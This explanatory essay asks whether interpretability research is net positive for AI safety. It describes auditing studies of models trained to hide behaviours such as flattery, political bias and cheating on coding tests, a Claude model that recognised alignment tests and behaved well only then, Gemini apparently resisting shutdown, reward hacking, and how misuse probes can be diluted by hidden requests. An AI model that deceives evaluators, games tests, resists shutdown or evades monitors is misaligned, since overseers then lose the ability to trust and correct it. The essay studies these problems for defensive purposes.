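# Is Interpretability Research Net Positive for AI Safety, Given Its Commercial Uses?

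## What is interpretability research, and what would make it net positive for safety?

Interpretability research explains the behaviour of AI models by studying their internal workings. Researchers examine the numbers a model computes between its input and its output, whereas most AI testing covers only the inputs and outputs. Researchers in one branch, mechanistic interpretability, try to identify the concepts and computations inside a neural network, the kind of system behind today's chatbots.

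The knowledge gained from interpretability research is dual-use. It can reduce risk by showing that a model is dangerous before anyone releases it, but it can also help a company sell that model or build a more powerful one, which may increase risk.

### Why a trained network is opaque to its makers

Programmers write the instructions that an ordinary program follows, but nobody writes the instructions in a neural network. Developers choose an architecture and data, then run a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the network's outputs score well. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review with 29 authors, notes that developers need to design only this training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. In his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who runs the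 AI company Anthropic, repeats his co-founder Chris Olah's saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built".

A developer can print out every number in a network and still not know what the numbers do, partly because the methods a network learns may look nothing like a person's. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned to do clock arithmetic using a Fourier transform, a way of breaking signals into waves. Researchers worked this out only afterwards. They also can't rely on asking a model how it works, because its explanation may not match what it computes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's model Claude adds 36 and 59. One internal path estimates the rough size of the answer while another computes the last digit. When a user asks Claude how it got 95, it describes carrying the one, the method taught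 in school.

### Activations, features and superposition

As a model processes a sentence, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Each position in the list is called a neuron. A neuron is easier to interpret if it stands for one thing, as a few do in some image models, where researchers have found neurons that respond to curves. Most neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things.

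The leading explanation is superposition: a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this in networks small enough to understand completely. They worked with features, patterns in the activations that correspond to recognisable concepts, and treated each feature as a direction in space. If feature *i* has strength *f<sub>i</sub>* and direction *w<sub>i</sub>*, the activations are the sum

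*h = f<sub>1</sub>w<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub>w<sub>2</sub> + … + f<sub>n</sub>w<sub>n</sub>*

"Toy Models of Superposition" gave a network five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon.

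Representing five features as the directions of a regular pentagon works as long as two non-neighbouring features are rarely active together. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is active at strength 1, its own direction reads 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 and the two far directions read −0.81, although those four features are absent. Researchers call these false readings interference. A filter that subtracts 0.31 and sets negative results to zero removes them all and leaves the true feature at a usable 0.69. But if two non-neighbouring features are active, each reads only 0.19 before filtering, while the absent feature between them reads 0.62.

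Only a few directions can be nearly perpendicular to each other in two dimensions, but in a space with thousands of dimensions the number is astronomically large. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. It is less settled how far the toy picture applies to real models, and Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether superposition is what networks actually do or only a useful way to describe it.

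### The tools, and one circuit

A probe is a small classifier that detects a chosen property, such as harmful intent, from a model's activations. Researchers train it on labelled examples, so they have to know in advance what they are looking for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that finds features without labelled examples. It learns to break the model's activations into a large set of features and to reconstruct the activations from the few features active at any one time. People or other AI models then label each feature by reading the passages that activate it. Anthropic found over 30 million features this way in one commercial model, including one for hedging or hesitating.

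An autoencoder loses information when it reconstructs a model's activations. Sharkey and colleagues report a test in which researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with the output of an autoencoder that had 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth as much computing power.

Steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. In the best-known demonstration, Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations.

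These tools support claims of different strength. A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) rank such claims by strength, and near the top they require an experiment that changes the feature and measures the effect on behaviour. They have reason to be strict, because on several common tests, autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones.

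*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) combines most of these elements in one experiment. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The model might have memorised the whole answer, or it might have gone from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin.

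To find out, the researchers trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates the model's computations as well as its activations. They then traced which features contributed to which others. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote the word "Austin". A chain of connected features like this is called a circuit. The researchers also found signs of a shortcut operating in parallel with this circuit.

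This was still only a hypothesis, because they had traced the imitation and not the real model. To test it, they suppressed the Dallas features in the real model. The Texas features weakened, and the model named other state capitals. Then they suppressed the Texas features and switched on features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". The swap showed that the answer depended on the Texas features, whereas a probe could have shown only that Texas was represented in the activations.

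The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and Anthropic estimated that a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of work. Automation has since reduced that labour. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) used language models to label the features for 100 questions like the Dallas one, and the pipeline recovered the intermediate step in 97. Suppressing that step made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying it made the answer more likely. In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues (2026) traced the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B, a model anyone can download. Steering one group of features made the model answer with the intermediate step, "Texas", with 93% probability. Capitals are a well-studied and rather easy case, though, and deception is unlikely to be as easy to trace.

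### An account with four entries

Developers can use the kind of intervention in the Texas–California swap to suppress a feature that drives deceptive answers, but they can also use it to improve a product by suppressing a feature that drives clumsy ones. Sharkey and colleagues' definition of understanding a network covers both uses. They measure understanding by whether people can use it to predict the network's behaviour, control it more precisely, or design a better network.

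"Net positive" therefore needs a definition too. Here it means that the risk of serious harm from AI is lower with the research than it would be without it. Profit and convenience count only where they change that risk. The account has four entries:

1. The risk that the research removes, because people detect dangerous behaviour sooner or repair it better.
2. The risk that it adds by speeding up capabilities, meaning what models can do, as distinct from whether they do what people want. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, call an increase of this kind a capabilities externality when it is a side effect of safety work.
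3. The risk that it adds or removes by changing decisions about deployment. Evidence of a fault can stop a release. Reassurance can hasten one, and whether that is bad depends on whether the reassurance is justified. Much also depends on which problems decision-makers notice. Wei Dai, a writer on AI alignment, calls a safety problem legible when company leaders and policymakers can see it and so are unlikely to deploy while it stays unsolved.
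4. A discount for whatever would have happened anyway. What remains is the counterfactual impact: the difference between what happens with a piece of work and what would have happened without it.

Call the first three entries *R*, *C* and *D*, with *D* positive when deployment becomes safer, and let *r*, *c* and *d* be the share of each that would have come about regardless. Then

*net effect = (1 − r)R − (1 − c)C + (1 − d)D*

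Nobody can estimate these numbers precisely, but the formula corrects a common mistake. People sometimes defend risky research by saying that others would have done it anyway. If that is equally true of every entry, the discount shrinks the total but cannot turn a harm into a benefit. It can do that only if some entries are discounted more than others. For example, companies might have found nearly all the capability gains without help but neglected the work on detection.

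### Which technology arrives first

Research can speed up capabilities and still be net positive for safety. The reason goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that people probably cannot prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but can affect how fast different technologies develop, and so the order in which they arrive. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others, and called this differential technological development.

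Suppose, using invented figures, that a reliable test for deception is 36 months away and a model capable of dangerous deception is 24 months away. The model would arrive a year before the test. If a piece of interpretability research brings the test forward to month 18 and, as a side effect, the model to month 21, the test will be ready three months before it is needed, even though capabilities have sped up. If another piece of research brings the test forward to month 30 and the model to month 15, it has made six months of progress on safety, but the time with a dangerous model and no test has grown from 12 months to 15.

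Even in the good case, every other safety project loses three months. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains that if new AI systems replace old ones twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to use the systems of any given level for safety work. A tool that advances both capabilities and safety has to help safety enough to make up for that lost time.

Hendrycks and Mazeika turn the idea into a test for individual papers by asking researchers to measure a method's effect on both general capabilities and its safety goal, and to show that safety improved by more than it would have by default. Their example is anomaly detection, a model's ability to flag inputs unlike anything in its training data. More accurate image classifiers already tend to be better at this, so researchers should credit a new method only with the improvement beyond what accuracy alone would bring. They add that the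 cautious course is to avoid capability side effects altogether.

In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2024) doubts that anyone can sort technologies so neatly. He points out that a missile shield, which looks defensive, may make a country readier to strike first. Bostrom's own 2002 paper listed superintelligence among the technologies worth hastening, and Nielsen suspects that few people would now agree. He concludes that independent people need to re-evaluate such judgements regularly. That seems right for interpretability, where the same method can help or harm safety depending on who uses it and for what.

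### The field, one more researcher, and a single project

People who argue about whether interpretability is good for safety are often answering different questions. One is whether the world would be safer if none of this research existed, though few people ever face that choice. The comparison removes the companies' own work along with everyone else's, so there is little need to discount for what would have happened anyway.

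A student picking a career, or a foundation with money to give, needs to know the marginal value of interpretability research, which is the good that one more researcher or dollar does. That value may depend mostly on how crowded the field is. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that a researcher should expect less impact on a crowded problem, however important it is. A problem is neglected when few people and resources go to it relative to its importance. Success can make interpretability less neglected, because companies may pay for more of the research themselves as it becomes more useful to them. The next person to join the field may therefore add little, even if the field is very good for safety. Someone who works only on what companies leave out can still do good, even if the field as a whole does harm.

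Interpretability projects can differ in their value for safety even when they use the same sparse autoencoder. One team might look for features that are active when a model deceives its users. Another might look for features that slow a model down on hard mathematics, so that engineers can train it better.

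## How much does interpretability do for safety so far?

Researchers had many hopes for interpretability before they had much evidence about it. In *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022), Neel Nanda listed 19 arguments he had heard for why the field would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. Nanda was then at Anthropic and now leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind.

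Most arguments that interpretability helps safety describe one of four uses. Developers could audit a finished model for misalignment, meaning aims that its makers did not intend, and release it only if they were confident that it was safe. They could monitor a model during training and stop early if something looked wrong, which would waste far less than discarding a finished model. They could diagnose failures by working out why a model gave a bad answer. Finally, their findings might persuade sceptical researchers, regulators or rival companies to slow down, for example if they caught a real model deceiving its users. A small discussion group that rated the arguments put help with diagnosis first and auditing for deception second.

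Deception matters so much here because ordinary testing is weakest against it. A deceptive model can give its testers the answers they want. Nanda hoped that its thoughts would be harder to disguise, because the model gets no feedback on how it represents them internally. He said that if aliens were reading his mind, he would not know how to think a deceptive thought that they would miss. Others in the group thought a model might deceive undetected out of habit, acting on old conclusions without scheming in the moment.

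### Segerie's critique

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie went through the list and rejected most of it. He argued that, in general, whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it.

On auditing, Segerie could not see how taking apart a piece of a model would help anyone detect deception. His example was research that worked out how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, picks the right name to finish a certain kind of sentence. He thought the more thorough plan of listing every feature in a model and looking for dangerous ones was doomed, because a feature for guns might only mean that the model can recognise a gun, and dangerous abilities such as hacking come from many harmless parts working together. He also quoted a point from Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, that there may be no deceptive thoughts to find, since a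 model that has never had a chance to seize power need not have planned for one.

Segerie suggested that reading a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, is an easier way to monitor it than interpretability. On diagnosis, he argued that interpretability mostly explains what people have already discovered by other means. For example, researchers first observed grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples, and only then looked inside the network. He called outreach, which uses interpretability to persuade people, the best case for the field so far. Even so, he expected that if a company ever caught a model deceiving people, it would probably find the deception with ordinary prompts.

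Nanda later wrote that he largely agreed with two replies to Segerie, by the AI safety researchers Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. Ngo thinks people cannot judge basic research by its foreseeable uses. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by Nanda's team, Ngo asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them.

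This is a fair defence of studying neural networks at all, but nobody can promise that a breakthrough will make AI safer if its uses are unforeseeable. Another commenter on the post pointed out that this kind of curiosity had also driven much of the progress in AI.

### Searching for planted secrets

Researchers have since tested the auditing route by planting a secret in a model and asking others to find it. In 2025 Anthropic held an auditing game with a model it had trained to pursue the hidden objective of getting high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Four teams searched for the objective without knowing what it was, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The DeepMind team counts extracting a hidden goal among the successes of sparse autoencoders. But four teams are too few to compare tools, and nobody can repeat the game after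 learning the objective.

Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 sets of tools using an AI investigator, because it can start afresh as often as needed. They gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B, a model anyone can download, one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some copies flattered users, some quietly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into the code. The researchers trained each behaviour into one set of copies with example conversations and into another with invented documents describing the model. They then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker method for some and a stronger one for others, making 56 models in all.

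The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with its target and usually had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end. With chat alone, it identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs.

The tools that helped most did not examine the target model's internals. The best one used a helper model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text, outside the chat format in which it had learned to hide its secret. This raised the success rate to 58%. A similar tool, which supplied the first words of the target's answer, reached 51.6%.

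Tools that used the target's activations did less well, and their value depended on how the researchers had trained the target. On models that had learned from documents and had only the weaker training against confession, five internal tools raised the investigator's success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models that had learned from conversations, they made almost no difference. After the stronger training, they lowered success by between three and four points. Steering the target towards honesty did the most harm. It cut overall success to 22.3% because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

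Sparse autoencoders did help with one model, which was quietly hostile to AI regulation. The investigator noticed the hostility in only one of 16 runs by chatting with the model, but in eight when it could see features related to regulation and criticism of government. With the best prompting tools, it noticed the hostility in 15.

In another case, the autoencoder produced a useful clue that the investigator didn't follow up. The target cheated on programming tests, and the active features included one for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and think it may narrow as agents improve. Today's best models are far more capable than Haiku 4.5, so these results probably understate what a good auditor could do with internal evidence, and may also understate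 what it could do with prompts.

### When the model's own account is false

Prompting also has an advantage in such tests if it can get the target to reveal what it is hiding. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that the more often a model with a planted bias stated that bias, the more often an auditor without internal access succeeded, with a correlation of 0.79. This advantage would presumably be smaller against a competent deceiver, which would reveal less.

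In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) removed this advantage by controlling how the models explained their decisions. They trained 720 copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule. Each case listed ten facts, and the rule used one to four of them. They also trained a third of the models to explain their decisions truthfully and another third to give confident false explanations. The remaining third were not trained to give explanations.

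An AI agent saw ten decisions, sometimes with extra information, and had to predict the rest. The table gives its average accuracy in per cent.

| Extra information | Truthful explanations | No explanations learned | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
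| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |

Asking the models worked best when their answers were truthful. When they were not, the best tool was relevance patching, a refined way of estimating how much each input contributed to the decision. It beat having no extra information by four to five points with ten examples, and by about ten points with only three. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing did not reliably help.

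Zhong and colleagues looked for the reason by checking what each tool's scores depended on. Relevance patching gave high scores to facts that the rule used. Several other tools gave high scores to certain facts whether or not the rule used them, and the autoencoder scores were no better than chance at distinguishing facts the rule used from facts it didn't.

The paper also proves a limit on how much any internal tool can add:

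*gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)*

Here *I* is the information that the tool's output provides about the model's next decision, beyond what the examples, the explanation and the new case already provide. It is measured in nats, and a fair coin toss carries about 0.69 nats. The tool cannot help if *I* is zero, and it can add at most five percentage points if *I* is 0.005.

An AI research agent then spent about 25 hours and 78 experiments trying to build a better method than relevance patching, and gained only one or two points. Zhong and colleagues find this worrying because a small model with a simple rule should be an easy case. The test was slightly unfair to sparse autoencoders, though. They can turn up possibilities nobody has thought of, but the agent already knew the ten facts that might matter, so that ability was of little use.

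### DeepMind's disappointment with sparse autoencoders

Nanda's team at DeepMind had already reached a similar view of autoencoders through its own work. It spent much of 2024 on them, hoping to translate any activation into a readable form. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the team improved the standard scores, which measure how accurately an autoencoder reconstructs activations and how few features it uses. Perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable, but the team could not say what merely reducing the error would let anyone do.

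Practical tests were more informative. The team had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would perform better than an ordinary probe on unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not. Results were also poor on unlearning, which means removing chosen knowledge from a model.

The team concluded that autoencoders are good for finding things nobody was looking for. Researchers had used them to find, for example, that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing. But researchers who already know what they want to study do better by collecting examples of it and using a simpler method. The team judged that the technique was useful but did not justify the field's level of investment, and moved most of its effort elsewhere.

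### An audit that internal tools rescued

The best evidence for interpretability comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic tested in 2025 shortly before releasing it. In the company's usual alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and when it recognised one it deliberately chose the most ethical action.

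Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the activations that represented this awareness and subtracted it while the model ran. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Sonnet 4.5 behaved badly in roughly 8% of cases when its awareness was reduced.

This work combined diagnosis and auditing on a commercial model before its release. It also produced a result that an executive can understand without knowing what an activation is. The original 0% still isn't credible, but the 8% is not a precise measure either. The steering only partly removed the awareness, so the true rate might be higher. It might also be lower, because steering can distort a model's behaviour, as the false confessions in AuditBench showed.

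The method was also one of the simplest available. Nanda (2025) stresses in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that plain steering worked better here than more complex methods, including sparse autoencoders.

Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behavior without studying its internals. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to resist being shut down, Nanda's team started by reading its chain of thought. The model seemed confused by conflicting instructions to finish a set of mathematics problems and to allow the shutdown. When the team told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

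### A second signal with different errors

In 2025 Nanda made a more modest case for interpretability than the one he once believed. He and many others had reasoned that only interpretability could make powerful AI reliably safe, because a deceptive AI can say whatever its overseers want to hear but cannot easily fake its thoughts. He now thinks this argument underestimates interpretability's own weaknesses. Superposition makes a model's internals harder to read, and researchers' best tools make errors even when the model is not trying to hide anything. Without a breakthrough, he expects neither internal nor external methods to be highly reliable (something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe) against an AI far more intelligent than people.

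He argues that interpretability can offer a signal that fails in different cases from other tests. Suppose, using invented figures, that behavioural tests miss 20% of deceptive models and an internal test misses 50%. If the misses are unrelated, only 10% of deceptive models get past both. But if the internal test misses 90% of the models that behavioural tests miss, 18% get past both, so it adds very little. An internal test's accuracy on models that pass every other test therefore matters more than its average accuracy. Benchmarks that report one overall success rate do not measure accuracy on those models.

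Nanda thinks such a signal would be worth having even if it stopped working on superintelligent systems, because earlier systems could be dangerous too. He would still probably rank reading the chain of thought above it. He went further in an interview with Robert Wiblin, who summarised his view of the field's most ambitious vision as "probably dead".

His team has changed its work accordingly and no longer aims to reverse-engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises researchers to start from a problem that matters for safety, choose a task on today's models that measures progress on it, and try the simplest method first. The team warns that such tasks can mislead. For example, a lie detector that catches only models thinking "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss a model that deceives strategically. The team also accepts that this approach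 is no longer mechanistic interpretability in the classic sense.

Critics think the change gives up too much. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that researchers who look inside models do extra work but must still beat easier methods that don't look inside, so the projects that survive are the ones that score well, whether or not they improve anyone's understanding. Ngo worries that most of the wider field no longer tries to solve misalignment and settles for small reductions in risk.

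The DeepMind team concedes that undirected research might produce the most important discoveries, and its members disagree about how much of it the field needs. But the team argues that many researchers already prefer such work, so an additional researcher should probably do something more practical. Practical results are also the better measure of the field's record so far, because discoveries that might come later have not yet reduced any risk.

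### Are neurons readable after all?

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, argued that the outlook is much better than this. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that they misread the evidence and that most neurons make sense as they are.

Cammarata's main example is InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network that he had helped study years before. Back then, researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. He retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of those neurons easy to interpret. He thinks that many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things developed from a single idea. One neuron in a language model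 began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

He estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, a modern language model, have one main job. A pole is one direction of a neuron's activity, positive or negative. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He warns that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and how much weak activity is included.

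*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that three prominent researchers were unconvinced by the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University said it was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly.

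*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) reports Goodfire's measurements on a newer Qwen model. The researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they were studying at each step, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of neurons, and a second model could use these descriptions to tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

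Researchers outside Goodfire have found some of the same results. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already reported in January, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that circuits need no more neurons than autoencoder features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

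There are two good reasons for caution. First, Goodfire's figures on weak activations come from a single model, so inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons at each step, but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, which leaves far more to follow. Second, testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts the researchers used. People want interpretability most for strange or hostile inputs, such as prompts designed to break a model's safeguards, and a neuron's description may fail on those inputs.

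Cammarata and Hilton may disagree less than their percentages suggest. Someone can know what most neurons in a network mainly do and still be unable to explain how thousands of them together produce a decision. Auditing a model for deception requires that explanation, or at least a reliable shortcut to it.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on safety tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as existing methods, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also helped show that most of the unlearning methods tested seem to hide hazardous knowledge without removing it, which matters to developers who rely on those methods. For detection and steering, the main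 attraction of neurons is that they come with the model and need no extra training.

### The size of the benefit

The evidence supports a real but modest safety benefit. Interpretability has been most useful for checking whether other safety measures work, as with the tests that Sonnet 4.5 recognized as tests and the unlearning that left knowledge in place. Correcting even one false 0% result is valuable, because a developer who believes it may release a model that needed more work.

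The case for auditing is weaker. In AuditBench, the average effect of internal tools on the investigator's success ranged from about minus four to plus seven points, depending on the type of target, while the best prompting tool added more than 22 points overall. This gives little reason to expect an internal audit to catch a deceptive model that good prompting had missed. Segerie's doubts about detecting deception therefore still look sound, although he underrated diagnosis.

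Interpretability's safety benefit could grow, because prompting works best on models that reveal their hidden behaviour and do not recognise tests, and Sonnet 4.5 had already learned to recognise them. Pando gives some idea of how much internal tools might then help. Relevance patching was about two points less accurate than the model's own explanation when that explanation was true, and more than five points more accurate when it was false.

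## What do companies gain from interpretability when they deploy AI?

Understanding a model better can help a company sell it as well as check it, and Amodei argues for interpretability on both grounds in his April 2025 essay. He describes a race between interpretability and the growing intelligence of models, and finds it basically unacceptable for people to know nothing about how very powerful systems work. He also argues that AI companies can't yet win much business in high-stakes finance or safety-critical work, because nobody can fully set limits on a model's behaviour and a few mistakes could do great harm. He calls opacity "literally a legal blocker" in mortgage lending, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions.

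Amodei hopes the profit motive will draw rivals into interpretability research. He writes that Anthropic will try to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability, especially in industries where explanations are especially valuable, and that competitors who don't want this should invest in interpretability too.

The customers Amodei has in mind need different things. A lender needs an explanation of one decision a model has already made. The operator of a chemical plant needs a limit on what the model might do in any situation, including untested ones. Explaining past decisions doesn't establish such a limit, and the auditing results so far suggest that nobody can yet supply one for a large model. Amodei himself thought it would probably take another five to ten years for interpretability to reliably diagnose problems in very advanced AI.

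### What a US lender has to explain

Amodei's claim about mortgages is the easiest of his claims to test, because the law sets out what lenders must explain. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Regulation B, which implements it, require US lenders that turn down an application to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. It isn't enough to say that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered.

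This duty is narrower than Amodei's wording suggests. It covers refusals and other unfavourable decisions about credit in general, not only mortgages. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. The lender can comply without tracing a circuit in the model, because it only has to know which few factors mattered most.

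With a traditional scorecard, a lender can find the main reason for a refusal by simple arithmetic. Suppose a lender awards up to 100 points each for income, payment history and length of employment, and requires a total of 210. Applicants who barely pass score an average of 70 on each factor. The lender refuses an applicant who scores 75, 30 and 65, for a total of 170. One method the commentary accepts is to compare this applicant with those who barely passed. Payment history is 40 points below their average and employment only five, so the lender gives payment history as the main reason.

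A language model that reads the whole application as text has no such columns. The lender could delete one fact at a time and see whether the decision changes, which requires no access to the model's internals. But if either of two old debts is enough for a refusal, deleting only one won't change the decision, so both debts will seem irrelevant even though they led to the refusal.

Internal tools might do better, but the evidence isn't encouraging. On yes-or-no decisions like a lender's, even the best internal tool in Zhong and colleagues' tests added only a few points of accuracy, and asking the model for its reasons worked well only when it had learned to give true ones.

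Another tool's output looks much more like what a bank would want. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic turns activations into ordinary prose. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. It doesn't explicitly reward readable or faithful descriptions, although the descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models the researchers tested.

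The descriptions sometimes mention a user's gender or occupation when the model could have inferred it from context. A lender would have good reason to look for such inferences, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act also forbids discrimination by sex. But a description that mentions gender shows at most that the model had inferred it, not that gender affected the decision. A lender could use the tool to start an investigation into a lending model, but couldn't rely on it for the reasons given in a refusal letter.

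Amodei is right that the law makes it hard for lenders to let an opaque model decide who gets a loan, but current interpretability tools don't solve this problem. Lenders can also avoid it by using a language model to read payslips and bank statements and leaving the decision to a scorecard they already know how to explain.

### How a monitor works inside a product

Companies get more from interpretability today by using it to watch for misuse. A monitor for this purpose can be as simple as a probe:

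1. Engineers collect examples of harmful and harmless conversations and label them.
2. They run the examples through the model and save the activations from a chosen layer.
3. They train the probe to tell the two groups apart. In the simplest kind, the probe learns one weight for each number in the activations.
4. When customers use the product, the probe scores each token, meaning each word or part of a word, as the model processes it.
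5. The system combines the scores. If the result passes a chosen threshold, it blocks the answer or sends the conversation for a closer check.

If *h* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant, the probe's estimate that a token belongs to a harmful conversation is

*p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(w·h + b)</sup>)*

The main alternative is to have a second language model read every conversation. This can work well, but if the second model is as capable as the first, it may double the cost of the service. A probe adds little computation because the first model has already computed the activations to answer the customer. Suppose a model uses 30 billion parameters to process each token, which takes about 30 billion multiplications. A probe that reads 8,000 activations adds 8,000 more, less than a millionth of the work.

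Combining the scores is hard in long documents. Suppose an attacker hides a 20-token request in a document of 10,000 tokens. If the monitor averages its scores, the request gets only 0.2% of the weight, too little to stand out. If the monitor takes the highest score, any harmless token can raise a false alarm. At a rate of one false alarm per 10,000 tokens, with independent errors, a harmless document of that length would raise at least one false alarm 63% of the time.

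When Google's researchers built probes for its Gemini models, they found that existing designs that worked on short inputs did badly on long ones. New designs worked better on long inputs, but the researchers also had to train the probes on varied examples to get them to work across different kinds of conversation. Google has since put probes into versions of Gemini that the public uses.

Goodfire reported in October 2026 that its own monitors caught 93% of malicious hacking sessions on Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The company put their cost at about $185 per million exchanges, compared with $200,000 for monitoring with a language model. Few companies would pay the higher price to check every conversation, so the lower price may allow them to monitor all their traffic instead of only a sample.

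A monitor's catch rate means little without its false-alarm rate, because attackers are rare. Suppose that 100 sessions in a million are malicious and a monitor catches 93% of them. If it also flags 1% of the harmless sessions, it raises about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than one flagged session in a hundred is a real attack. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, fewer than one flagged session in ten is a real attack.

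False alarms are an especially serious problem in cybersecurity, where a defender's request can look almost the same as an attacker's. Both may ask a model to find a flaw in software and show how to exploit it. A company that blocks every such request loses customers whose work makes other people safer.

Companies can reduce this problem by using the probe as a first filter and a language model as a second. The cost is then

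*total cost = cost of probe + (share flagged × cost of language model)*

At Goodfire's prices, if the probe flagged 1% of exchanges and the language model checked only those, the total cost would be $185 + 0.01 × $200,000, or $2,185 per million exchanges. The language model could dismiss many of the false alarms, but it could not catch attacks the probe missed. Google's researchers also found that combining probes with language models gave high accuracy at low cost.

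Companies can monitor the model's own behaviour as well as the customer's. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire built probes that detect this behaviour as it happens. A probe can be useful for monitoring even though it can't show that the model "knows" it is cheating, since it can pick up a pattern that merely tends to occur alongside cheating.

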